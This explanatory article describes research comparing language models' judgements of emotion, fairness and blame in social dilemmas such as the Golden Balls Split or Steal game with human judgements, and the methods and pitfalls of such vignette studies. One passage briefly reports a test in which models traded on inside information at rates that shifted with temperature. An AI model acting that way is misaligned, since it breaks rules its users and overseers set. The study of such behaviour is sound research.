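# Whether Language Models Judge Emotion, Fairness and Blame in Social Dilemmas as People Do

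## Social dilemmas and the judgements people make about them

In a social dilemma, each person gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. To cooperate is to choose the action that serves the pair or the group at some sacrifice or risk to oneself; to defect is to choose the action that serves only oneself. Flatmates who each leave the washing-up to the others are in a social dilemma, and so are countries that fish the same sea. Researchers have used small games with this structure since 1950, mostly to study how people choose. People also judge the choices they see others make. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give such judgements too when asked, and researchers have begun to compare their answers with human judgements and with psychological theory.

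Suppose John and Bill are on a game show with $10,000 at stake. Each secretly picks one of two balls, marked "Split" and "Steal". If both split, they get $5,000 each. If one steals and the other splits, the one who stole takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Before they choose, John and Bill firmly tell each other that they will split. John then splits, but Bill steals.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, put this story to four language models, along with versions in which the two men choose differently. The story raises the questions of how John and Bill each feel, whether the outcome was fair, and who is to blame for John going home with nothing. Most readers will have an answer to all three by the end, and their answers tend to be related. Someone who thinks John is furious, for example, probably also thinks that Bill cheated him. But a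 reader's answer to one question doesn't always predict the others, and seeing how they can differ requires knowing what the players stood to win and lose.

### The games and their payoffs

The show, *Golden Balls*, is real and ran on British television from 2007 to 2009. Its final round is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both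 do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

Without the story, the game has two players who each cooperate or defect, and four payoffs. A player gets *R* (the reward) if both cooperate and *P* (the punishment) if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *T* (the temptation), and the cooperator gets *S* (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. For example, the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* uses 5, 3, 1 and 0 for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*. Each outcome has a two-letter name, with the choice of the person being judged first. CD means that this person cooperated and the other defected. If John cooperates and Bill defects, the outcome is CD for someone judging John and DC for someone judging Bill.

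| Outcome | Person being judged | Other person | Payoffs in a standard prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs in Split or Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | $5,000, $5,000 |
| CD | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | $0, $10,000 |
| DC | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | $10,000, $0 |
| DD | defects | defects | 1, 1 | $0, $0 |

In the standard game, if the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from their own payoffs alone. But if both players reason this way, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating.

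Split or Steal differs slightly from the standard prisoner's dilemma. A player whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal, so *P* and *S* are equal. Stealing is therefore never worse than splitting, but it is better only when the other player splits. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) call the game a "weak" prisoner's dilemma for this reason in *Split or Steal?*, a study of contestants on *Golden Balls*.

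This matters for the judgements because once Bill has stolen, John gets nothing whether he splits or steals. In the standard game, a betrayed cooperator can think that defecting would have earned 1 instead of 0. John can't think that, because stealing would only have stopped Bill from getting the money. The tie also makes a split harder to interpret. As van den Assem and colleagues point out, a contestant who expects the other to steal might split anyway, because it costs nothing to look nice on television. In the standard game, cooperating with an expected defector means giving up money, so it reveals more about the person who does it.

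Two other games are common in research on cooperation. In the donation game, one person, the donor, decides whether to pay a cost *c* so that another person receives a larger benefit *b*. The donor is always better off refusing, but a population does better if everyone gives when their turn comes than if everyone refuses. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whatever each put in. The multiplier is set so that each contribution increases the group's total money but returns less to the contributor than they put in.

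*A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* describes a two-person case in which each player starts with $1, and whatever the two contribute grows by half before they share it equally. If both put in the full dollar, each ends up with $1.50. If one puts in the dollar and the other nothing, the contributor ends up with 75 cents and the other with $1.75. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, except that players can also contribute part of their dollar. A player who puts in 40 cents is not clearly a cooperator or a defector, and unfairness becomes a matter of degree.

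### How one outcome can produce different emotions

The table shows that John got nothing, but that isn't enough to tell us how he feels. Appraisal theory, the approach to emotion behind much of the research on this question, holds that emotions follow from a person's appraisals of an event, which are evaluations of whether it served their goals, whether it was fair and who was accountable for it. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues write in *Appraisal theories of emotion* that the link between appraisals and emotions is stable, while the link between events and emotions varies from person to person and occasion to occasion.

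John might go home angry, regretful or disappointed. He is angry if he thinks the outcome was unfair and blames Bill for breaking his promise. He feels regret if he blames himself for trusting a stranger with $10,000 at stake. He is only disappointed if he accepts that people steal on game shows and that this time it went against him. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, but his emotion depends on whom or what he holds accountable and whether he finds the result unfair.

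Yeo and Jaidka use only these three appraisals. Pleasant emotions differ from unpleasant ones in whether the outcome served John's goals. Fairness and accountability then distinguish emotions within each group, such as anger from guilt or gratitude from relief. Other researchers would use a longer list. Moors and colleagues report wide agreement on a core that includes goals, certainty, control and who or what caused the event, but some theories add fairness and others leave it out. The links between appraisals and emotions are also only tendencies. People sometimes get angry without thinking that anyone treated them unfairly, and a theory that predicts anger from unfairness will fail to predict their anger.

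People in different places may also appraise the same event differently. Moors and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans were more likely to blame others and feel anger. If that holds for game shows, a typical American and a typical Japanese person in John's place would feel different emotions, so any comparison between models and people should specify which people.

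Appraisal theory began as an account of the person who has the emotion, but onlookers seem to reason in much the same way, and in both directions. Forward inference runs from the situation to the emotion. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) asked observers what Split or Steal players would feel. They built a model that reproduces the answers by inferring what a player wanted and expected, then comparing the result with both. For a betrayed player, observers predict disappointment, envy and contempt. The researchers note that they modelled what observers expect players to feel. Their study did not test whether players actually felt those emotions.

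In backward inference, people use someone's emotion to work out what happened, taking regret as a sign that the person expressing it was responsible and anger as a sign that someone else was. In *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions*, van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015) asked 179 Americans to imagine a friend describing a recent car accident. Some read that the friend grew angry while telling the story, some that the friend was full of regret, and some read nothing about emotion. None were told how the accident had happened. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far the friend's own behaviour had caused the friend's feelings, and the ratings averaged 5.56 after regret and 3.90 after anger. When they rated how far another person had caused those feelings, the averages were 3.36 after regret and 5.27 after anger. Both averages fell in between when the story mentioned no emotion.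 Ratings of who was responsible for the accident itself followed the same pattern.

Van Doorn and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who recalled being disappointed attributed it to circumstances beyond their control. This fits the third John. It also suggests why one might mistake his disappointment for anger, because both emotions follow a bad result that he did not cause and differ only in how he appraises Bill.

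### Causation, responsibility, blame and wrongness

People who ask "Who is to blame?" may want to know several different things. To tell these apart, we can keep the outcome fixed, with "Steal" in Bill's ball and nothing for John, and change the rest of the story.

Suppose a stagehand had swapped the labels, so that Bill picked a ball he thought was "Split". Bill's choice still caused John's loss, in the sense that John would have had $5,000 if Bill had picked the other ball. But if responsibility is the degree to which a person is accountable for an outcome, Bill is hardly responsible, because he didn't know which ball he was picking. The stagehand is more plausibly responsible for the loss.

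Now suppose the labels were right and Bill stole on purpose, because the host had told him, falsely, that John was about to steal. This time Bill is responsible. He knew which ball he held and what it would do. How much to blame him is a further matter, because blame is moral criticism of a person for a bad outcome after one has counted the excuses and justifications, and Bill has at least the beginnings of an excuse. (It is a thin one. If John really had been about to steal, Bill would have got nothing either way, so stealing protected none of his own money.)

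Wrongness concerns the act, so an onlooker can think it wrong that Bill promised to split and then stole, yet blame him only mildly because of what the host told him. Another onlooker may deny that it was wrong because everyone on the show knows that promises there are unreliable. Contestants themselves seem to take a similar view of some lies. van den Assem and colleagues found that contestants were less likely to split with an opponent who had earlier tried to vote them off the show, but did not seem to hold earlier lies against anyone. The study compares such lies to bluffing in poker. However, those lies were about how much money a player's hidden balls contained, and people might think it worse to break a promise to share the jackpot.

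In some versions of the story that Yeo and Jaidka gave to models, John thinks that he was mainly responsible for the outcome. He might well think so, since Bill could take the whole prize only because John chose to trust him. It doesn't follow that anyone should blame John. A respondent can name John when asked about responsibility and Bill when asked about blame without contradicting themselves.

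Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that how much weight people give to what someone intended and believed, relative to what happened, depends on whether they are judging wrongness, blame, punishment, praise or character. If so, a language model could match people's judgements of how wrong Bill's act was but not of how much blame he deserves, and researchers would need to ask both questions to find this out.

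### Judging and choosing

John and Bill had to choose, while someone who hears their story only has to judge. Malle and Robbins (2025) treat moral behaviour and moral judgement as separate phenomena in *Modern Moral Psychology*, and researchers have studied both using *Golden Balls*. Van den Assem and colleagues examined the choices of 574 finalists across 287 episodes, with jackpots averaging over $20,000, and found that they split 53% of the time. Houlihan and colleagues studied the judgements of onlookers, who had nothing to win. We can't infer either set of results from the other, because a contestant may find stealing contemptible and still steal.

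Even a single player's feelings and choices can depend on different things. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from people who played twenty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer character that they believed was another person. The character played either generously or exploitatively, and its face reacted to each round as either a cooperative or a competitive partner's would. Players' feelings depended mostly on the character's expressions, while their choices depended strongly on its choices. The study measured feelings and not moral judgements, so it is only indirect evidence here, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring what people think of a partner from how they treat that partner.

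The same caution applies to language models, since a model might cooperate when it plays the game but not judge Bill as people do, or condemn Bill but steal in his place. Testing whether models judge as people do therefore requires giving them the onlooker's task. Yeo and Jaidka do this with John and Bill. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) do it with the donation game in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They told 21 models that one person had helped or refused to help another, and asked whether the first person was good or bad.

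It matters whether models judge social dilemmas as people do, partly because people already bring their conflicts to models. Pires and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT seek personal advice or help with decisions about other people, and they expect some users to go further and let a model judge others for them. Someone who describes a quarrel over a shared debt and asks who is in the wrong will get a verdict on fairness and blame, and may act on it. It also matters because some researchers have models fill in questionnaires that they would otherwise pay people to answer.

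These uses have somewhat different requirements. A model that stands in for human participants has to reproduce human judgement, including its mistakes. If people blame Bill too harshly, the model must do so too. A model that gives advice does not have to share those mistakes. If a friend of John's asks whether Bill deserves forgiveness, a sounder judgement than the average person's might be more helpful. But the friend will also want to know what to say to John that evening, and to help with that, the model has to judge correctly whether John is angry with Bill or with himself.

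## How a vignette test is built and scored

A vignette is a short written scenario in which a researcher varies chosen details and holds the rest fixed. Researchers write many versions of a story to see which changes alter the model's answer, because a single version shows little about how the model judges something like betrayal. For example, if a model reads one story in which Bill betrays John and rates John as furious, the cause may be Bill's broken promise, the lost money or just the word "Steal".

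### Building the scenarios

Suppose a researcher takes the four outcomes of Split or Steal and varies whether the players promised to split and whether they are friends or strangers. Combining every outcome with every context gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. This is a full factorial design, meaning that it includes every combination, and it separates details that tend to occur together. People who betray someone have often promised not to, so outside an experiment it is hard to tell whether an onlooker minds the betrayal or the broken promise. In this design, half of the betrayals break no promise. If the model predicts less anger when the researcher removes only the promise from the story, the promise must have contributed to its prediction.

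Writing a large grid by hand is slow, so in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the parts of each story. In one story, Amy is applying to two colleges. The model wrote two versions of what she wants, two of how much influence she thinks she has over the decision, and two of what the colleges decide, which makes eight scenarios. The researchers used appraisal theory to assign an emotion to each scenario. They then hid each of the four pieces of information in turn (Amy's goal, her sense of control, the outcome and her emotion) and asked for it. This gave 32 questions per story, covering both forward and backward inference. Twenty stories, with and without pictures of facial expressions, gave 1,280 questions.

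There are still only twenty stories, and anything odd about Amy's affects every question about her. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten models but used only twenty moral dilemmas, so its uncertainty estimates treat the dilemma, not the single answer, as the unit. More answers make the result for each dilemma more stable, but they can't show whether it would hold for a new dilemma.

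The researcher should also phrase each version in several ways. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues recommend this in *Machine Psychology* (2024) because slight changes in a prompt can significantly change a model's output. If a model rates CD and DD differently in only one of five paraphrases, the difference probably comes from the wording.

This control makes vignettes quite different from real disputes. Readers don't lose $10,000 as John does, and they don't know how the two men treated each other earlier in the show unless the writer includes it. They are also told outright that Bill stole, whereas a flatmate looking at a full sink has to guess whether the other one forgot or shirked. Some vignettes even state the appraisals, for example that John finds the outcome unfair. The model then only has to connect unfairness with anger, which is easier than working out from the events that John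 would find them unfair. People who read the same vignettes face the same limits, so the comparison between model and people is still fair, but it shows less about how the model would handle a real quarrel.

### Asking the question

The researcher next writes the question, which has to ask for a judgement rather than a choice, because a model's answers to the two can differ. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), the model Aya-23 called diverting a runaway trolley permissible in 2.8% of its answers, but chose to divert it in 30.4%.

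The answer format also matters. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen gave language models short stories that 106 people had already judged. In the stories about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, GPT-4o's ratings of each emotion's strength accounted for 61% of the variation in people's ratings. When GPT-4o had to pick one of the four emotions instead, its choices accounted for none of the variation in people's choices. There were only a few such stories, so the exact figures may not mean much, but the two formats would have led a researcher to very different conclusions.

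Models' answers to multiple-choice questions also depend on the order and labels of the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study of whom models would spare when a driverless car's brakes fail, which had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preference. They also found that the study had distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favoured one label would seem to favour one kind of person. Some of the apparent preferences vanished once they corrected the imbalance.

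Newer models can have the same problem. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna picked the first of four options in 97% of queries. Brucks and Toubia (2025) found in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* that telling models the order and labels were random did not help, but averaging over every combination of order and label removed the bias. However, if a model nearly always picks the first option, few of its answers depend on the story, and averaging can't recover the judgments the bias has hidden.

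Bias is harder to remove from yes/no questions. If a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of what Bill did?", it may be rejecting the act, favouring the word "no" or favouring the option printed last. Huang varied these independently and measured each effect on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang compared questions about approving and opposing the same act. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, it favoured the affirmative answer to both kinds of question, with a bias of 0.42.

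Graded ratings were much steadier in Huang's data, which is a good reason to ask a model to rate John's anger from 1 to 7. A model might still favour certain numbers. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) checked for this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, while studying how models apply rules, such as a ban on shoes meant to keep a floor clean. Characters broke the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. They then reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement that the character had broken the rule. Wording and purpose still affected the ratings of all four models in that experiment.

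### Running the model and checking its answers

A language model generates text by drawing each word, or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, which makes results easier to reproduce but hides how close the alternatives were. If a model gives a probability of 51% to a rating of 5 and 49% to a rating of 2, it returns 5 every time at temperature zero. Gandhi and colleagues used temperature zero to find each model's main answer, then drew twenty answers at temperature 1 to compare with the range of people's answers.

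The temperature at which a model is run can change its result. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a test of whether models trade on inside information. Changing the temperature moved one model's violation rate by as much as 48 percentage points. Repeating a run of 300 trials at the same temperature changed the rate by 3 to 10 points, and a lower temperature did not reduce this variation.

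To decide how many runs are enough, *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) looks for the number at which two random batches of a model's answers no longer differ significantly. But both batches come from the same pool, so any significant difference between them is due to chance, whatever their size. Calculating how precisely the runs estimate the average seems more useful. If a model's answers on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the average is about 0.19 with ten runs and 0.06 with a hundred. Ten runs would then be enough to detect a one-point difference between CD and DD, but not a difference of a tenth of a point.

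Before scoring, the researcher needs to check that the model took in the details that vary. A question such as "Who took the money home?" tests this, preferably in a separate run so that it doesn't influence the rating. Many studies use a more general attention check, which shows only that a respondent is following instructions. Nunes and colleagues discarded 992 of GPT-4o's 3,840 ratings because the model had failed their attention check. Researchers should report losses this large in the results, since the remaining answers may not be typical of the model.

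### Choosing a reference standard

Whether 7 is a good rating for John's anger depends on what the researcher compares it with. One option is a prediction from appraisal theory, which is available for every cell of the grid with no extra work. A mismatch then means that the model departs from the theory, but people may depart from it too. In Gandhi and colleagues' stories about safety and expectation, the emotion predicted by the theory matched people's majority choice only 41% of the time, while participants matched one another's majority choice 69% of the time. A model that followed the theory perfectly would therefore have answered rather unlike a person. The researchers instead scored the models against the participants' answers.

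When a test scores a model against a sample of people, a mismatch means that the model differs from those people when they are asked in that way. The model isn't necessarily wrong. The people may be blaming Bill too harshly, or they may all come from one country.

Labels agreed by experts suit questions that need careful thought, such as whether an excuse should reduce blame. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) collected responses to twelve new moral scenarios from moral philosophers and from other people, then kept the best response from each group. This gives a standard of good moral reasoning, but how closely a model matches the philosophers does not show whether it judges as ordinary people do.

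Human disagreement limits how high any of these scores can go. If 64% of people say that Amy is disappointed and the rest choose other emotions, no single answer can agree with more than 64% of them. This was roughly the case in Gandhi and colleagues' stories about goals and control, where participants agreed with the majority's choice of emotion 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with it 62% of the time, only slightly less often than the typical participant.

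Models sometimes scored higher than participants, which is possible because the researchers scored each answer against the majority's answer. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, although hardly any person would. Such a score shows that the model is good at predicting the usual answer, but not that it understands emotions better than people do.

### Turning answers into scores

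Take an invented example. People and a model rate how angry a player will be after each outcome, from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | People's average (invented) | Model's average (invented) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| DC | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DD | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Correlation measures pattern agreement, or whether the model's ratings rise and fall across scenarios as people's do. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the ratings, is about 0.89. If the researcher counts any rating of 4 or more as "angry", the model classifies all four outcomes as people do, for an accuracy of 100%.

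Yet the model's ratings are off by 1.5 points on average. This mean error measures level agreement, or how closely the model's ratings match people's. A model that answered 3 every time would have the same mean error but could not tell the outcomes apart. Neither measure can replace the other. Hota and colleagues report both kinds, and the two also disagree in their data. On the basic emotions, DeepSeek-R1's ratings accounted for 68% of the variation in people's ratings, with a typical error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four harder negative emotions, the error was smaller, at 0.03, but the ratings accounted for only 20% of the variation. This can happen when people's ratings lie close together, because a model can then be near all of them without following the differences between them.

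The invented model's more serious fault is that it rates anger at 7 after both betrayal (CD) and mutual defection (DD), while people expect more anger after betrayal. A test of interaction, which measures whether the effect of one factor depends on another, will detect this. In people's ratings, the partner's defection adds 4 points of anger if the player cooperated and 2 if the player defected, so the interaction is 2 points. In the model's ratings, it adds 6 points either way, so the interaction is zero.

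The partner's defection increases anger for both people and the model. The player's own choice doesn't change the average for either. People's ratings average 3 whether the player cooperated or defected, and the model's average 4. A researcher who looked only at each factor's main effect would wrongly conclude that the model had reproduced the human pattern.

Some evidence suggests that models reproduce interactions less well than main effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 76% of 111 published main effects in media research but only 27% of the 22 interactions. This comparison slightly overstates the models' weakness, since interactions also replicate less often with human participants. Still, much of what matters in a social dilemma is an interaction, such as betrayal, which combines the partner's defection with one's own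 cooperation.

A model's answers can also have the same average as people's without being distributed the same way. If half of a sample rates John's anger at 1 and half at 7, a model that always answers 4 has the right average but matches no individual rating. Researchers therefore compare the distributions of answers as well as the averages. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) puts each dilemma to a model once for every human judgement and compares the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's. If 70% of people's verdicts on Bill's choice and 95% of the model's are "acceptable", the gap is 25 percentage points. For ratings, Gandhi and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

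### Scenarios the model already knows

All these scores can mislead if the model's training data included the test material or a report of its results. Classic experiments are especially vulnerable to this problem, called training-data contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that they could recall the items of well-known psychological questionnaires and how to score them.

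In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of thirty published moral scenarios to alter its meaning. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the originals, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered versions. When a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. People disagreed more about the altered scenarios, but nearly 190 people rated each one, so noise in their averages can't explain much of the drop in correlation.

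Nunes and colleagues obtained a more favourable result by writing new stories that were not online when the models' training data ended. In these stories, a rule's wording and purpose both affected the models' judgements, as they did people's. Both people and models also gave slightly less weight to the wording than in the old stories. Nobody had predicted this difference, and a model could hardly have memorised it. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because they used different tasks and mostly different models. But Schröder and colleagues kept most of each familiar sentence, which may have drawn the models towards the familiar answer. If so, researchers who want unfamiliar material should write new stories instead of lightly editing old ones.

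It is also better not to name the experiment in the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant's turn. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine task, but it conformed in 83% of trials when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, and in 39% when the prompt named the experiment but the material was new. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the experiment was named. Bose measured behaviour, not moral judgement, but naming the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt could plausibly have a similar effect.

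It is hard to show that a scenario is new to a model. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) searched public training collections for distinctive phrases from its scenarios and found few or none, but could not search the private collections used to train commercial models. Tests of a model's memory also need a control. *Seeing Is Locating* tested whether GPT-6 Luna could pick out the original text of a published description from among altered versions. The model favoured the original 47.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This would have looked like memorisation if the study had not also tested descriptions that had never been published, for which the figure was the same.

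### Repeated answers and samples of people

A hundred runs of one model can vary less than the answers of a hundred people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model at temperature 1 gave the highest possible rating in every trial of one condition, while people's ratings varied. At any temperature, a model can only produce answers to which it already gives some probability. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word associations, the models' answers were less varied at every temperature than those of a hundred people, and they generally became less typical of what people say as the temperature rose.

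Nunes and colleagues chose a temperature for each model to match the spread of human ratings as closely as possible, but the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings still averaged 0.57, against 1.16 for people. This distorts any effect size that divides a difference by the spread. The same one-point difference between CD and DD would be about 0.9 standard deviations for people and 1.8 for GPT-4o.

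Some researchers try to restore the variety of human answers by giving the model personas, which are descriptions of the people it should imitate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined this practice in four public datasets. In three of them, the model's answers to a typical question still had only about half to two-thirds the spread of people's answers. In all four, guessing the average human answer for everyone predicted individuals better than the model did. In one dataset, the same people had answered the same questions twice, and 61% of the variation in how they departed from the average persisted. A perfect predictor could therefore have accounted for 61% of that variation, but the model accounted for about 5%.

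Widening the spread of a model's answers doesn't solve this. In another of the datasets, further training on people's answers raised a model's spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how particular people would answer particular questions.

Persona studies also require many choices, such as which model to use, how much to say about each person and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, re-examined a published persona study with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried several set-ups and reported only one could make the same method look like a close match or a failure, depending on which one they reported.

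## Which emotions models expect after cooperation and betrayal

To test whether a model predicts John's feelings as people do, we need people's predictions, which Houlihan and colleagues collected for all four outcomes of Split or Steal. They showed 554 people a clip from *Golden Balls* in which the host explains the rules and two players try to talk each other into splitting. For each of eight games, each person then saw a photograph of one player, the jackpot (from $2 to $207,365) and both players' choices, and rated how strongly that player would feel each of twenty emotions.

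Money accounts for the broad pattern. People expected more pleasant emotions when the player won something (CC and DC) and more unpleasant ones when the player won nothing (CD and DD). But they also expected different emotions when the winnings were the same, with more envy and contempt after CD and more guilt and regret after DD. A player who steals successfully (DC) wins twice as much as one who shares (CC), yet people expected about the same joy in both cases. They expected more relief and gratitude from the player who shared, and more guilt from the one who stole.

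### From a choice to an emotion

The researchers built a computational model of how onlookers might arrive at these predictions. It begins by working out what a player wanted from what he chose. It assumes that players care, to different degrees, about money, about not getting more than the other player and about not getting less. Each player also has some idea of what the other will do. In an anonymous version of the game, the expected value of a choice *a* is

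E[*U*(*a*)] = Σ *p*(*b*) × [*w*₁·*v*(money − *m*) − *w*₂·*v*(lead) − *w*₃·*v*(shortfall)]

The sum runs over the other player's two possible choices, *b*, and *p*(*b*) is how likely the player thinks each one is. The lead is how much more the player gets than the other, and the shortfall is how much less. The three weights measure how much the player cares about each term, and *m* is what the player expected to win before learning the size of the jackpot. The function *v* shrinks large sums, because a second $50,000 means less to most people than the first. Because the real game is televised, the full model also includes how much the player cares what the audience will conclude about the player's three weights.

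Players in the model usually choose the option with the higher expected value, but not always. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work out which wishes and beliefs probably led to a player's choice. If a player splits, the model infers that he cares less about money than a player who steals, is more reluctant to take an unfair share, minds less about getting less than the other player, and probably expected the other player to split too. A separate group of people drew very similar conclusions from a single choice.

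Next, the model appraises the outcome in the light of those wishes and beliefs. It computes how good the outcome was for the player, how far it differed from what he expected, and how good it would have been if he, or the other player, had chosen differently. With $10,000 at stake, the comparisons with other choices look like this in money alone:

| Outcome | Player wins | If the player had chosen differently | If the other had chosen differently |
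|---|---|---|---|
| CC | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| CD | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| DC | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| DD | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

After CD, John could not have won anything by choosing differently, but Bill's choice cost him $5,000. After CC, John has $5,000 that Bill could have taken from him, which helps explain why people expect gratitude. The model makes similar comparisons for fairness and reputation, and produces nineteen appraisals in all.

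Finally, it converts the appraisals into emotions, using weights that the researchers fitted to the 554 people's ratings. They tested the model against another 1,512 people, who predicted the emotions of twenty players from a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google. The model scored 0.854 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in both level and pattern. When the researchers stopped it from using a player's choice as evidence of what he wanted, the score fell to 0.762. When they removed everything except money, the score fell to 0.663, and the model largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect.

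The researchers fitted the last step to human ratings, so the good fit doesn't prove that people go through these steps. It does suggest that onlookers consider fairness and reputation as well as the payoffs. They also consider who is playing. People thought that getting less than the other player would bother the software engineer who had split more than a city councilman who had split, and they expected the engineer to feel more envy if the other player stole. The human rating for a betrayed player is therefore an average over players whom people see rather differently.

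### Expected, felt and visible emotions

Onlookers can be wrong about what players feel. In the twenty-round game that Angelika-Nikita and colleagues analysed, 319 players reported joy, anger, sadness, regret or no emotion after every round. Joy was the most common answer, at 42% on average. Each player faced a computer character with either cooperative or competitive expressions. The cooperative character smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the player, while the competitive character did the reverse. Players reported more joy after CC if they faced the cooperative expressions, and more joy after DC if they faced the competitive ones. However, players knew that their partner would see their answers, so some may have reported what they wanted the partner to see.

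People also use a partner's expressions to predict what the partner will do. The study builds on work by De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), who call this reverse appraisal. A partner who smiles after both players cooperate seems to value cooperation and will probably cooperate again. One who smiles after exploiting someone seems selfish and will probably do it again. This is backward inference, but here the observer already knows what happened and uses the emotion to infer the partner's goals.

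Most written scenarios leave out players' faces, and seeing a face changes which emotion people infer. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (Han, Yau et al., 2024) compared people who only read the outcome of a game with people who also watched a seven-second video of the player's reaction. After CD, readers most often chose sadness (32%) and anger (29%), while viewers most often chose surprise (33%) and joy (32%). Players often smiled after a bad outcome, and one smiled wryly while mouthing a profanity at her partner. The researchers chose the most expressive clips, so ordinary reactions may be even harder to read.

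A model that predicts sadness or anger after betrayal may therefore agree with people who read the story and disagree with people who saw it happen. The readers also disagreed among themselves. No emotion got a third of their answers, so most people would fail a test that accepts only one emotion as correct after CD.

### The same four outcomes, given to language models

Han and colleagues also gave the readers' task to four language models. The text described Split or Steal with a $10 pot and changed one rule so that two players who both steal get $1 each, which makes the game a standard prisoner's dilemma. Each model gave probabilities for joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and no emotion after each outcome. The researchers repeated every prompt twenty times, averaged the answers, and compared the averages with the distribution of people's answers.

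GPT-4's probabilities typically differed from people's by about 6 percentage points. The typical error was 14 points for Gemini, 15 for Llama 2 and 20 for GPT-3.5. The researchers tested the GPT versions available in February 2024 and the Gemini and Llama 2 versions available in May 2024. GPT-4 did well partly because the format let it divide its answer between sadness and anger where people were split.

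But the list of emotions left out envy, contempt, guilt, regret, relief and gratitude, which separate CD from DD, and CC from DC, in the predictions that Houlihan and colleagues collected. So GPT-4 could have matched people on the seven options without distinguishing a player whose partner betrayed him from one who tried to steal and failed. The test also used only one story with four outcomes, so it provides little evidence of whether GPT-4 would do as well if the same dilemma were presented in another form.

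### Adding appraisals to the story

Yeo and Jaidka used three stories and varied the appraisals as well as the outcome. One story is about John and Bill. In another, Alex and Peter run rival firms and agree to cooperate on an AI venture worth $10 million, and then each decides whether to cooperate or compete. In the third, Kelvin and Brenda have been dating and agree to commit to each other, and then each decides whether to commit or "ghost" the other.

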